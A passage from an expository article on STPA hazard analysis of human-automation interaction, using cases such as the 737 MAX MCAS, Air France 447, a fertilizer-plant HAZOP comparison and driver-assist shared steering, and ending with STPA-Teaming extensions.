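Dan Carey, then president of the union for American Airlines pilots, told Congress that the claim about US pilots was presumptuous and had no factual support. Carey had an interest in defending pilots, but Boeing's own simulator result supports his objection. A test pilot, who should be better prepared than most airline pilots, took more than ten seconds to respond. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, agreed that pilots must be able to handle emergencies,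 but argued that designers should first avoid building "inadvertent traps" into the aircraft.

Training is a legitimate safeguard, and the NTSB includes it among the possible remedies. A manufacturer that relies on training has to provide it and test whether it works, and Boeing did neither for MCAS. It expected pilots to apply their training for a runaway stabiliser to a failure that looked different, and it never showed them that failure in the simulator with the accompanying alerts. Both Boeing's original assumption and the claim that better crews would have coped need to be tested with ordinary pilots who face all the warnings and get no advance notice.

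Even good results from such a test might not have justified the design. In the earlier example, with one false reading per million flight hours, a recovery rate of 99% still led to ten times the permitted number of catastrophes. If MCAS had compared both sensors and switched itself off when they disagreed, the crew would not have had to counteract it after a single faulty reading.

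## Analysing people and automation as controllers in one system

Analysts who use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treat pilots and software as two controllers of the same aircraft, then look for ways in which either could act unsafely, even if nothing has broken. Boeing's engineers instead started from an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and assumed how pilots would respond to it. Nancy Leveson developed the accident model behind STPA, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), and later wrote a handbook on STPA with her MIT colleague John Thomas.

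### Accidents as failures of control

In that handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a Tupolev airliner landing in Moscow in 2012. Its thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft on the runway. Deploying them in the air is dangerous, so the system kept them shut until switches detected weight on the wheels. The aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to open as they always had, so they raised engine power to stop sooner. With the reversers still shut, the engines pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment.

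Conventional hazard analysis divides a system into parts, studies each one and combines the results. According to Leveson and Thomas, this works if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together and have no feedback loops or other indirect effects on one another. On the Tupolev, the protection and the pilots each followed a sensible rule, but the two rules together created the danger.

In STAMP, safety depends on keeping a system within constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. Losses happen when people, machines and their surroundings interact in a way that breaks a constraint and no controller prevents it. A broken valve can cause this, and so can a bad design or management decision. Leveson therefore defines risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints, whereas conventional methods define it by the probability and severity of failures.

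The controllers form a hierarchy. Software and operators control the physical process, managers control the operators' training and instructions, and regulators oversee the company. Each level acts on the one below and needs feedback from it.

### Who could have stopped the Moerdijk reaction

Responsibility, authority and accountability apply at every level of this hierarchy. For each controller, an analyst can ask what it is responsible for, which actions it can take, and what feedback would show whether those actions are working. The table lists the answers for the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant, based on Leveson's analysis.

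| Controller | Responsibility | Authority | Missing feedback or knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Start the reactor, and stop it if something seemed wrong | Adjust heat and flows, trip the process by hand | How fast the temperature was rising, and what the alarms meant |
| Process control software | Keep the process within limits | Almost none during a start-up | The location of hot spots, because the reactor had too few sensors |
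| Operations managers | Provide trained operators and sound instructions | Choose the crew, have the instructions reviewed | Whether the instructions were correct |
| Designers and hazard analysts | Identify dangerous reactions | Change the design, order tests | That the new catalyst could react with ethylbenzene |
| Dutch regulators | Oversee the plant's safety | Inspect it and report violations | Whether the company followed its procedures, beyond a few spot checks |

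Nothing the operators could see contradicted their belief that the reactor was starting too slowly. People find it hard to judge how fast a temperature is rising under those conditions, and the plant did not calculate the rate for them. The pressure swings and the alarms seemed normal for a start-up.

The operators had written their own instructions without the necessary experience, and no safety expert had reviewed them. The instructions left out the nitrogen flow because both the operators and the designers thought this flow was not critical. Managers had also assigned people who lacked the qualifications required by the site's own safety report.

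Engineers had configured the software for normal operation, so it helped the operators least when they needed it most. It did not stop the process when temperature and pressure became unsafe, and it had no automatic reset to reopen the gas discharge.

Information also failed to move up and across the company. The changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell sites, though without an explosion. Leveson could not establish whether the analysts at Moerdijk never received this information or thought it did not apply to them.

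The missing temperature rate, the unreviewed instructions and the lack of an automatic stop are facts about the plant. An analyst could have found all three before the start-up by asking what the operators would need to stop a runaway reaction. The managers' reasons are less certain, since sympathetic explanations are easy to construct after an accident and Leveson concedes that the official report leaves some of those reasons to guesswork.

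### The four steps of STPA

Thomas (2018), in *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions*, sets out STPA in four steps. Here they are, applied in hindsight to MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down on the 737 MAX:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss here is the death of people aboard, and one hazard is that the aircraft dives when it should be flying level or climbing.
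2. They draw the control structure. The pilots and MCAS can both move the stabiliser. MCAS receives a reading from one angle-of-attack sensor, while the pilots have their instruments, the warnings and the feel of the control column.
3. They go through every control action and look for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard.
4. They work out loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might take an unsafe action or why a safe command might not have its intended effect.

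In the third step, analysts check each action for four types of unsafe control. The 737 MAX provides an example of each.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| A necessary action is missing | The pilots leave the stabiliser motor on while MCAS keeps pushing the nose down |
| An action causes a hazard | MCAS pushes the nose down when the angle of attack is normal |
| An action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The pilots switch off the motor before they have brought the aircraft back into trim |
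| An action stops too soon or lasts too long | The pilots stop trimming before they have cancelled the whole MCAS movement |

The third example resembles what happened on Ethiopian Airlines 302, and the fourth resembles the last minutes of Lion Air 610.

A full description of an unsafe control action always includes the controller, the action, whether the controller provides the action or fails to, the context, and a reference to the hazard. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a computer that shifts a car into park while the car is moving. The context is essential because the same action may be right at another time. For example, pushing an aircraft's nose down is dangerous in normal flight but necessary near a stall. "Pilot error" would not be an acceptable entry because it specifies neither an action nor a context.

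For the fourth step, Thomas sorts scenarios into four classes according to where the control loop goes wrong:

- The controller receives correct information but still acts unsafely.
- The controller's information is wrong, late or missing.
- The controller gives a safe command, but the command doesn't arrive or nothing carries it out.
- The command arrives, but the process does not respond as it should.

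MCAS acting on a false sensor reading is an example of the second class, and a pilot pressing the electric trim switches after disconnecting the motor is an example of the third.

Analysts then turn the scenarios into requirements. From the false reading, they could derive a requirement that MCAS compare readings from both sensors and stop if the readings disagree. They can start before the design is finished, while changes are still cheap.

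A Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor, so people could think of this scenario without STPA. STPA's potential advantage is that the team would have written the scenario down, linked it to a hazard, and had to answer it with a requirement or a recorded reason for doing nothing.

### Why an unsafe action can seem right

The basic method tells analysts to look for reasons behind a person's unsafe action but, according to *Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017), gives little guidance on why people behave as they do. The paper extends the method to treat the human controller in more detail. It divides the explanation of a person's action into three parts: what the person believes, how they came to believe it, and how they chose an action given those beliefs.

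A person's beliefs are of three kinds. Some are about the state of the process, including which mode the automation is in. Others are about how the process behaves, such as whether the automation will brake for an obstacle. The rest are about the environment, such as whether there is an obstacle.

*STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016), a joint project of General Motors and MIT, applies this model to a car that parks itself. In one unsafe control action, the computer does not react to an obstacle and the driver does not brake. The driver may not have seen the obstacle, may have seen it without realising that it is in the car's path, or may believe that the car will brake for it.

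Analysts then ask how each false belief arose. The system may have switched itself off without the driver noticing, or the driver may have noticed the change but not understood it. Thomas gives a similar case in which a driver briefly grabs the steering wheel, which turns the system off, and then doesn't steer because they think it is still on.

A driver with correct beliefs about the car and the obstacle may still fail to brake. They may not know that the brake pedal works during automatic parking, may try to switch the system off instead, or may be waiting for it to brake. These problems need different remedies. For example, a clearer "off" indicator would help a driver who grabbed the wheel to switch the system off, but not one who is waiting for the car to brake.

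The project compared four designs, each automating more of the task than the one before. The table shows how many unsafe control actions the analysts found for each.

| Design | What the car does | Driver's unsafe actions | Computer's unsafe actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Steers | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| Level 2a | Also brakes | 41 | 13 | 54 |
| Level 2b | Also shifts gear and accelerates | 38 | 28 | 66 |
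| Level 3 | Also detects and responds to obstacles | 44 | 28 | 72 |

The number of entries in the driver's column hardly changes as the computer takes over. Levels 2b and 3 share 32 of the driver's unsafe actions, so moving to level 3 removed six and added 12. These counts don't measure danger, because some unsafe actions are far more likely or more harmful than others, and analysts could divide the same behaviour into more or fewer entries. But they show that automating a task gives the driver new ways to act unsafely, which a designer would miss by counting only the tasks the driver no longer performs.

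### Air France 447

France and Thomas demonstrated their extension on how pilots control pitch during stall recovery, using scenarios from Air France 447. The aircraft's autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilot flying was startled and, while levelling the wings in turbulence, inadvertently commanded a steep nose-up change. The aircraft no longer had automatic protection against a high angle of attack, and it stalled. The crew took no recovery action, and everyone aboard died.

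Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, so the unsafe control action was the crew's failure to do this while the aircraft was stalled. The Flight Safety Foundation gives two beliefs about the aircraft's state that could explain this failure. The crew may have thought the stall warnings were false, or mistaken the airframe's shaking for a sign that they were flying too fast. A pilot who thinks the aircraft is too fast has a reason to keep the nose up, since lowering it would add speed.

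The next step in the model is to explain how such beliefs could survive. The crew knew that they had lost reliable airspeed readings, which gave them some reason to distrust other indications. NASA (2012) lists a repeating series of wrong inputs, prompted by a cascade of signals from the aircraft's systems, among the direct causes. A false belief about the aircraft's behaviour may also have contributed, because a pilot used to automatic protection might not expect that the aircraft could stall. This is a conjecture that an analyst would have to check by interviewing or testing pilots.

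The official findings emphasise the crew's poor awareness of the situation. *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure* (2016) calls this focus inappropriate and argues for an explanation at the level of the whole system. Although the crew did omit the checklist for unreliable airspeed, explaining their beliefs gives designers something to improve, such as how the aircraft alerts pilots to the loss of protection.

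Thomas applied the same kind of reasoning to Asiana Airlines 214, where the autothrottle stayed in HOLD and did not stop the speed from falling. One way to take it out of HOLD was to disconnect the autopilot and turn off both flight directors, which display guidance to the two pilots. The pilot flying had called for the flight directors to be turned off and assumed that the other pilot had done it. Given that assumption, the pilot flying was right to expect the autothrottle's wake-up function to add thrust. Thomas recommends making this function work in HOLD too, and finding ways to confirm callouts.

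Both analyses explain accidents whose outcome was already known. They show that the model can organise the evidence, but an analyst working before an accident would face many possible false beliefs without knowing which one would matter. Testing the method requires cases in which the analysts don't know what went wrong.

### The fertilizer-plant comparison

In 2022, Jamal and colleagues tested STPA against the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), and Leveson considers this the most scientific comparison of the two so far. They used a system that removed carbon dioxide at a real fertilizer plant and had both automated and human controls. A HAZOP team had analysed the system before it went into operation. Later there was a hydrogen fire, and a second team applied STPA to it.

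Leveson reports that the STPA team did not know about the fire and could use only information from before the plant started operating. Each team had experts with more than a decade of experience in its method. The HAZOP team knew the plant better and had more than twice as many people and more than twice as much time. Independent reviewers also checked its results for gaps.

The HAZOP produced 436 actions, mostly about matters such as interlocks, alarms, procedures and loss of flow. It missed the requirement that a valve supplying seal gas close when the methanator, a reactor in the plant, tripped. The absence of this requirement contributed to the fire. The STPA team identified the causes of the incident and the corrective actions the plant later adopted.

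Both methods found physical problems such as blocked valves. The HAZOP did not adequately cover missing logic in the automation, missing feedback, or operators' mistaken assumptions about what the automation would do. It also did not adequately cover conflicting commands, such as an operator ordering a valve to open under the same condition that triggers an automatic trip downstream. Another gap was a trip function that works in every case except one, which is likely to confuse an operator who has learned to rely on it.

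This is good evidence that STPA can find a serious problem that a competent HAZOP missed. It is weaker evidence that STPA is the better method overall. The researchers chose a plant where the HAZOP had already failed to prevent an incident, so the comparison could not have favoured HAZOP. A fair estimate of how often each method misses problems would also need to include plants that had an accident after an STPA analysis.

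A second HAZOP team might also have found the missing requirement, just by reviewing the system again. Leveson does not report how many recommendations the STPA team made, so readers cannot tell how much unnecessary work came with the useful findings. Thomas also appears to have co-written the study, and so has an interest in its result.

### Evidence from aviation

A case from Rolls-Royce avoids part of the hindsight problem, because the analysis came before the events it anticipated. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes an engine control system that had passed the standard assessments and two years of flight tests. An STPA analysis published in 2014 then found 30 additional causes of unsafe behaviour, and the system needed several late design changes.

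Other aircraft received control systems with the same intended functions, which the FAA approved without STPA. On an aircraft with one of these systems, both engines shut down unexpectedly in operation. A second double shutdown followed with a system also approved without STPA. Thomas and Van Houdt report that both events happened as the earlier analysis had predicted, through a combination of missing requirements, inconsistent automation and pilot actions that the safety assessment had not anticipated. After the second event, the software and procedures changed in ways that matched the earlier recommendations. This is the most persuasive single case, although the claim that the events matched the predictions rests on Thomas's own work.

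Thomas and Van Houdt also report an FAA-sponsored evaluation in which about 20 specialists from the FAA, NASA and other aviation bodies learned STPA and applied it to real systems. The specialists compared their results with those from standard methods and with problems that had appeared in service. They found flaws that other teams had overlooked, and all who answered the relevant question said STPA was better at identifying assumptions about human factors.

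Most participants also believed that STPA would catch the problems of the 737 MAX more reliably than current practice. But the project had included long discussions of what went wrong with that aircraft, so they judged this in hindsight. More than 80% of the participants had worked in certification and safety assessment, so their approval is some evidence in favour of STPA. It does not replace a controlled comparison, and the evaluation did not include a full certification project.

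### Probabilities, skill and effort

Aircraft safety rules set a maximum probability for a catastrophic failure, but STPA does not produce probabilities. Leveson and Thomas reply that calculating a probability assumes failures follow a statistical pattern, which software and human failures don't. A participant in the FAA evaluation added that a number for human performance is misleading because it ignores the context.

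The reply is stronger for software than for people. Psychologists can measure how often people miss a failure under stated conditions, as Parasuraman and colleagues did with the simulated fuel and meter tasks. Those figures may not apply to a different cockpit or car, so researchers should repeat the measurements in the right conditions. An engineer who has found 44 ways for a driver to act unsafely also has to decide which to address first, and can't do that from the list alone.

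Analysts could combine the two approaches by using STPA to find the false beliefs and combinations of warnings that matter, then testing how many ordinary users recover from them. For the 737 MAX, STPA might have led Boeing to include the stick shaker and the airspeed alerts in its simulator test, and the test could have shown how many crews coped. Participants in the FAA evaluation likewise suggested using STPA alongside existing methods on large airliners.

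The results also depend on who does the analysis. Thomas and Van Houdt say that a team typically needs an experienced STPA facilitator, that success is limited without one, and that becoming one usually takes years of practice. Harrington warns in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (2025) that analysts without a background in human factors may miss important unsafe interactions, and provides prompts to help them. The prompts extend France's work from operators to the managers and organisations above them.

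Thomas's four classes of scenario are another attempt to reduce this dependence. He reports that they make results more consistent between analysts and have revealed previously overlooked scenarios in every application so far. The second claim implies that earlier STPA analyses missed some of those scenarios, so the method was incomplete before the classes were introduced and may still be.

Outside work has also used the human extension. *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (Stoll, 2020), a University of Stuttgart thesis, applied it to the safety pilot of a German research aircraft. Stoll found the method workable and derived recommendations for design and training, though only for selected parts of the system.

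Reports differ on how much effort STPA takes. The STPA team at the fertilizer plant needed less than half the time of the HAZOP team, and Leveson reports that in other industries STPA has cost less than other standard techniques, particularly once analysts are trained. But training takes time, and Thomas acknowledges that the newer scenario method takes longer to learn and may or may not take longer to perform. The work also grows quickly. In the parking example, each of the 72 unsafe actions at level 3 could have several scenarios.

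Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that in all of the many evaluations comparing STPA with older methods, STPA found everything the older methods did and more, at much lower cost. In a 2026 article, Leveson was more cautious about HAZOP, writing that very few scientific comparisons exist and that many published ones have weaknesses, including simple applications and STPA teams with too little experience. The later assessment fits the evidence better. STPA has found serious interactions between people and automation that standard analyses missed, but nobody has yet shown how often STPA misses such interactions.

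## Finding hazards in the combined actions of person and automation

Suppose a ladder falls off a lorry, and the driver behind swerves around it while the car's lane-centring system is on. The swerve is sensible, and the system is working normally when it steers back towards the middle of the lane. But if both steer at once, the car may hit the ladder. STPA analysts usually list unsafe actions one controller at a time, so they can overlook a hazard that comes only from the combination. Several researchers have extended STPA to search for such combinations.

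### Where the driver belongs in the diagram

In an STPA control structure, the controller with the most authority goes at the top. When France and Thomas extended STPA to explain people's actions, they put the human there, above the automation. In *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control*, Monkhouse and Ward (2024) accept this for a person who supervises a machine, such as one in an industrial plant, but argue that it misdescribes a car. With lane keeping assistance, the driver and the automation both apply force to one steering wheel. In a steer-by-wire car, which has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, software can mix their two inputs. The driver supervises the automation while sharing the low-level task of steering with it.

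Analysts using STPA can avoid this mistake by drawing a second line directly from the person to the process, as for the pilots in the MCAS example. But they may still examine only one of the two controllers. *An STPA Safety Analysis Case Study of a Collaborative Robot Application* (Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues, 2021) studies a robot arm on a mobile base, which a worker guides by two handles. The base stands still while the worker picks up objects, but follows the worker sideways during drilling. To keep the demonstration small, the paper lists unsafe actions only for the controller that moves the base, although the worker and the robot move together.

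Monkhouse had already developed an alternative diagram, which divides driving into three levels. The strategy level covers planning the route and judging whether conditions suit the automation. The manoeuvring level covers actions over a few seconds at a time, such as following another car or going around an obstacle. The control level covers steering and braking within fractions of a second. The driver, the automation or both can work at each level, so an analyst can see where their work overlaps.

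The diagram also lets an analyst compare what each controller detects. When a car cuts in from the next lane, adaptive cruise control may not detect it until it is well into the driver's lane. An attentive driver notices earlier visual cues and may cancel the cruise control before then. For a second or two, the two controllers have different process models of the road.

### Dividing up the driving

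Monkhouse demonstrates her method on Highway Assist, a level 2 system sold by Alfa Romeo. It combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring on multi-lane highways, and the driver must keep a light hand on the wheel. After the driver presses the button, the system may take several seconds to start, and a ring around the speedometer turns green once it is steering. A driver who doesn't check the ring could think the system is steering before it is.

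Monkhouse first breaks the driving into competencies, such as following other vehicles. For each, the analyst records three role responsibilities: who does it, who monitors it and who keeps it safe. The table shows the higher-level competencies for Highway Assist. At a lower level are five basic tasks, such as turning the steering and applying the brakes, which she assigns entirely to the automation while it is on.

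| Competency | Who does it | Who monitors it | Who keeps it safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain speed | Automation | Automation | Driver |
| Stay in position in the lane | Automation | Both | Driver |
| Follow other vehicles | Automation | Both | Driver |
| Avoid obstacles | Automation | Both | Driver |
| Decide who has right of way | Both | Driver | Driver |
| Comply with traffic rules | Both | Driver | Driver |
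| Watch the surroundings | Driver | Driver | Driver |

In the first row, the automation sets and checks the speed, but the driver must keep it safe, for instance by lowering it when conditions get worse. The driver has the authority to change the speed but no routine task that would draw attention to it. This is a possible hazard, so the analyst needs to check whether the driver has enough information and time for the duty, which the table does not show.

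Monkhouse's detailed case study assigns the task of avoiding obstacles to the automation, as shown here, but her main account of the method assigns it mostly to the driver. Both answers are reasonable because the row covers two tasks, braking for a slower vehicle, which cruise control can do, and steering around an object such as a ladder, which only the driver can do. An analyst should therefore split the row. Otherwise a designer might conclude that the car avoids obstacles and make too little allowance for a driver who has to swerve.

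Engineers can also disagree about the entries. At a workshop with Oxbotica, which develops self-driving software, team members filled in the table for their own system and gave different answers. Monkhouse could not tell whether the method was unreliable or the engineers knew different things about the system. Either way, it is better for a team to find disagreements about who monitors a task before the design is finished.

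### The swerve, step by step

The full description of Highway Assist has nine control actions. Monkhouse concentrates on the two that the driver and the automation share: changing the car's path and changing its speed. As in standard STPA, she checks each action against the four types of unsafe control, but she does this separately for each competency that uses the action and also considers pairs of competencies that might use it at the same time. This produces eight unsafe actions for steering and ten for slowing down.

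Three of the steering entries concern a driver who is avoiding an obstacle:

- The driver does not override lane centring, and the car continues towards the object.
- The driver steers around the object while lane centring steers back towards it.
- The driver and lane centring steer in the same direction, and together they turn the car so sharply that it becomes unstable.

The analyst then uses a list of questions to find out why each might happen. Monkhouse took some questions from the STPA handbook and some from France's work on mental models. She added others about timing, such as whether a person has enough time to evaluate an event and choose a response. The table lists some of the causes she found when both controllers steer.

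| What the analyst asks about | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| The controllers and their information | A fault stops lane centring from switching off when the driver steers |
| The car's response | The two steering inputs add up to more than the tyres can grip |
| The driver's understanding | The driver feels a routine lane correction and thinks the car is avoiding the object |
| The driver's reaction to the system | The driver feels the wheel push back and stops turning it |
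| The driver's choice of action | The driver steers too gently to switch the system off, and it corrects the movement at once |

Only the first cause involves a fault. Driver monitoring would not help in the last two, because the driver has already seen the object, has the authority to avoid it and begins to do so.

Monkhouse turns these causes into safety requirements. The system must switch off when the driver turns the wheel past a set angle or faster than a set rate. All automatic control must stop within a set time after the driver steers, brakes or accelerates. The car's stability control must be able to override both steering inputs, and the driver must not be able to turn it off while Highway Assist is on.

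She leaves the angles, rates and times blank, and they are difficult to choose. If a slight movement switches the system off, a driver may do this by accident and let the car drift out of its lane, a scenario her analysis also includes. With a high threshold, a hesitant swerve will not override the system. The method identifies both dangers, but engineers would need tests with drivers to find a suitable value, or a better way to arbitrate between the driver's steering and the system's.

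The requirement to stop all automatic control could also create a new hazard. Suppose the car is braking automatically for slower traffic when the driver swerves. A car that followed the requirement literally would release the brakes during the swerve. The driver might not expect this and could enter the next lane too fast. Analysts therefore need to repeat the search after adding a safeguard, because the safeguard changes which actions occur together.

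In one of the ten entries for slowing down, the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a stationary one. Highway Assist can't brake hard enough, so it issues a takeover request to the driver. A driver who has never had such a request may be startled, and an inattentive one needs time to decide whether to brake or change lane. If sunlight washes out the display, the driver may not see the request.

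### Did Monkhouse's method find anything new?

Monkhouse compared her results with the lane-centring study by Becker and colleagues to show that her method finds hazards other analysts miss. She found two problems that she could not find in theirs. In roadworks, lane centring might follow old, erased markings instead of the temporary ones. The car might also become unstable, a hazard she considers a critical omission from a study of a system that steers.

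The comparison does not show that Monkhouse's method is better. Becker and colleagues deliberately limited their study to malfunctioning electronics, which excluded the roadworks problem. They also examined lane centring by itself and in more technical detail, whereas Monkhouse examined a whole feature. She concedes that the two analyses were not directly comparable and that her own experience may have led her to the roadworks case. She describes the evaluation of her method as "somewhat inconclusive".

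Monkhouse's diagram may at least save effort. It has nine control actions for lane centring and cruise control together, while Becker and colleagues' diagram has more than 20 for lane centring alone. But Monkhouse found that her simpler diagram could not explicitly show how the steering, brakes and other systems coordinate to turn the car.

She also applied the method to automated lane keeping systems, level 3 features that drive at up to 60 kilometres per hour. The regulation for these systems has at least 19 clauses on transferring control and five on whether the driver is available. Her analysis added a requirement to allow more time for a handover in difficult conditions, since a driver who can easily take over on a quiet, straight road may find it hard on a busy commuter route.

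Monkhouse did most of the case studies herself, and acknowledges a bias towards showing where the method works. The Oxbotica workshop was too short for the engineers to apply the method fully. She suggests a better test, in which one team would use her list of questions and another only the STPA handbook, ideally on a car intended for production. If the first team found more serious shared-control problems, that would suggest the questions had helped.

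### Nine ways for controllers to work together

Monkhouse's examples have one driver and one automated system. Aviation designers are planning larger teams, such as a pilot who directs several uncrewed aircraft, and they want the machines to cooperate as human crews do. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) identifies nine kinds of interaction that a hazard analysis of such a team should cover. The table explains each one with an example.

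| Interaction | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | The controllers' process models agree | Driver and car both register the ladder |
| Lateral coordination | Controllers coordinate directly, without a superior | Collision-avoidance systems on two aircraft arrange for one to climb and the other to descend |
| Mutually closing control loops | One controller helps another complete its control loop | One pilot calls out the airspeed while the other flies |
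| Shared authority | More than one controller can act on a process | Driver and lane centring can both steer |
| Transfer of authority | One controller hands control to another | A car asks its driver to take over |
| Dynamic authority | What a controller may do changes during operation | A drone may choose its own route only after it loses radio contact |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Who directs whom changes | A drone that was following becomes the leader |
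| Dynamic membership | Controllers join or leave the team | A drone with a low battery goes home |
| Dynamic connectivity | Links between controllers appear or disappear | A hill blocks the radio signal |

Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions between controllers that they found in the aerospace literature. On average, systems not yet in service combined more of the nine kinds than systems already in use. They caution that their sample is not representative. The difference still suggests that designers are planning forms of teamwork that safety analysts have little practical experience with.

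### Sixteen combinations

Kopeikin (2024) built these interactions into an extension called STPA-Teaming. Analysts who use it look for unsafe combinations of control actions as well as single unsafe actions. For each combination, they state what every controller does or fails to do. They look for gaps, overlaps, poor transfers and mismatches in authority.

In the fallen ladder example, the two controllers are the driver and the automation, and the two actions are braking and steering. Suppose the ladder is too close for the car to stop, and the car is going too fast to swerve without slowing down. Avoiding the ladder then takes both actions. The automation can brake, but it steers only towards the middle of the lane, so the driver has to swerve. Each controller can brake, steer, do both or do neither, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations.

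| | Automation does nothing | Automation brakes | Automation steers | Automation does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Driver does nothing** | Gap | Gap | Gap | Mismatch |
| **Driver brakes** | Gap | Gap | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| **Driver steers** | Gap | Safe | Gap | Overlap |
| **Driver does both** | Safe | Safe | Overlap | Overlap |

In the seven gaps, nobody brakes or nobody steers. In the three mismatches, the car brakes and steers, but only the automation is steering, and it can't go around the ladder. In the three overlaps, the driver swerves and the automation steers against the swerve. A gap can also involve an overlap, for example if both controllers steer and neither brakes.

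Only three combinations are safe, and one of those is safe only if the driver and the automation together don't brake so hard that the car behind hits their car.

The grid shows why it isn't enough to judge each controller separately. In two of the columns the automation does not brake, which is dangerous only if the driver doesn't brake either. An analyst using basic STPA can include the driver's behaviour in the context, but has to think of it first. A complete list makes the analyst consider every pairing, including those that seem too unlikely to mention.

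### Eight orders of starting and stopping

A safe combination of actions can become dangerous if they happen in the wrong order. For two controllers and two actions, Kopeikin and colleagues list eight orders in which the first controller starts or stops one action before the second starts or stops the other. The table applies these eight to the swerve with the automation acting first, and another eight have the driver acting first.

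| The automation... | before the driver... | Possible danger |
|---|---|---|
| starts steering | starts braking | None from the order alone |
| starts steering | stops braking | Lane centring comes back on while the driver is still avoiding the ladder |
| stops steering | starts braking | The car drifts because the driver has not reacted yet |
| stops steering | stops braking | None, if the driver is steering |
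| starts braking | starts steering | None, if the driver still swerves in time |
| starts braking | stops steering | Braking begins in mid-swerve and the tyres lose grip |
| stops braking | starts steering | The car enters the swerve too fast |
| stops braking | stops steering | The brakes release in mid-swerve |

Monkhouse's requirement to stop all automatic control could cause the last order. An analyst working through the table would have found that order without imagining the whole scenario.

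Analysts can examine the handover of a single action in the same way. If the automation stops steering before the driver starts, nobody steers for a moment. If the driver starts first, both steer until the automation stops. Trying to eliminate one of these problems risks creating the other. A brief overlap is probably safer than a gap, as long as the automation gives way as soon as the driver pushes against it.

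### Keeping the list short

The number of combinations grows quickly. With *n* controllers and *m* actions that each of them can take or not take, there are 2^(*n* × *m*) combinations, ignoring order. Two controllers and two actions give 16, three and three give 512, and four and four give 65,536. No team could discuss them all, so Kopeikin developed an algorithm that uses abstraction to limit the number and automates part of the search.

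The ladder shows how abstraction can save work. An analyst can first treat the driver and the automation as a single controller and ask only whether anybody brakes and whether anybody steers. Three of the four possible answers are dangerous no matter who acts, because an essential action is missing, and they cover all seven gaps in the grid. The analyst then has to divide only the fourth answer, in which somebody brakes and somebody steers, into its nine detailed combinations. With three controllers and three actions, the first round would have eight cases instead of 512.

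How much work abstraction saves depends on what the analyst does with the answers that look safe. Six of the nine combinations covered by "somebody brakes and somebody steers" are dangerous, although the answer sounds safe. An analyst who stopped at that answer would find every gap but miss the conflict between the driver and lane centring. Abstraction is safe when the controllers are interchangeable, as two identical drones may be, but a driver and a lane-centring system are not.

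### From a combination to its causes

Once analysts have found an unsafe combination, they have to explain how it could occur. In STPA-Teaming, they first consider how each controller might have decided on its part in the combination. They then use the nine kinds of interaction to look for problems between the controllers, and finally look for other causes.

In the overlap, the driver has seen the ladder but the car's camera has not recognised it, so the driver's and the car's process models differ. They coordinate only through the force on the steering wheel, and the driver can't tell from it whether the car is avoiding the ladder or centring itself. The transfer of authority fails if the driver turns the wheel too gently to switch the system off. These causes resemble Monkhouse's, so for one driver and one system, an analyst might learn as much from her simpler method. A systematic list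 of combinations is more valuable for larger teams, because their conflicts are harder to think of unaided.

Kopeikin tested STPA-Teaming on crewed and uncrewed aircraft that operate as a team, and found causal factors that were not in an earlier hazard analysis of the same system. This suggests the new steps are useful but, as with the fertilizer plant, a second look at the system might have been enough to find them. Kopeikin also invented the method and is probably unusually good at applying it. A stronger comparison would give the same system to independent teams who didn't know the earlier results, then have other experts judge how serious each new finding was.

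Basic STPA can also find some problems of this kind. Kopeikin and colleagues give an example from an earlier analysis of a drone fleet, in which software proposes a plan and a human operator must approve it. The software updates the plan so often that the operator is always reviewing a new version and may approve it after it has stopped suiting the mission. The operator has full authority over the plan but never has enough time to exercise that authority properly. A fair test of STPA-Teaming would therefore have to count only what it adds to a good basic analysis.

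Other researchers have begun to use the approach on early designs. In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, Bishop applied STPA-Teaming to a concept for linking aircraft by laser. The aircraft must keep their lasers pointed at each other while they move, so each depends on what the other does. Bishop found that poor coordination could break the link, as could failed components. Bishop worked at MIT under Leveson, who also supervised Kopeikin, so this is not independent confirmation.

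Poh, Leveson and Copeland (2025), in *Designing Safe Highly Automated Human-Machine Systems Using an Stpa-Based Approach*, use STPA before anyone has decided what to automate. They derive the control responsibilities needed to fly an aircraft safely, then compare ways of dividing them between the pilot and the automation. Designers can then avoid some dangerous combinations of actions, for example by giving an action to only one controller.

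### STPA-Coordination and a drone course

In STPA-Coordination, a separate extension from 2017, analysts check a control structure against nine elements that good coordination needs, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. These elements are conditions for working together, whereas Kopeikin's nine kinds of interaction describe how controllers work together. *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA-Coordination to teams of people and autonomous machines.

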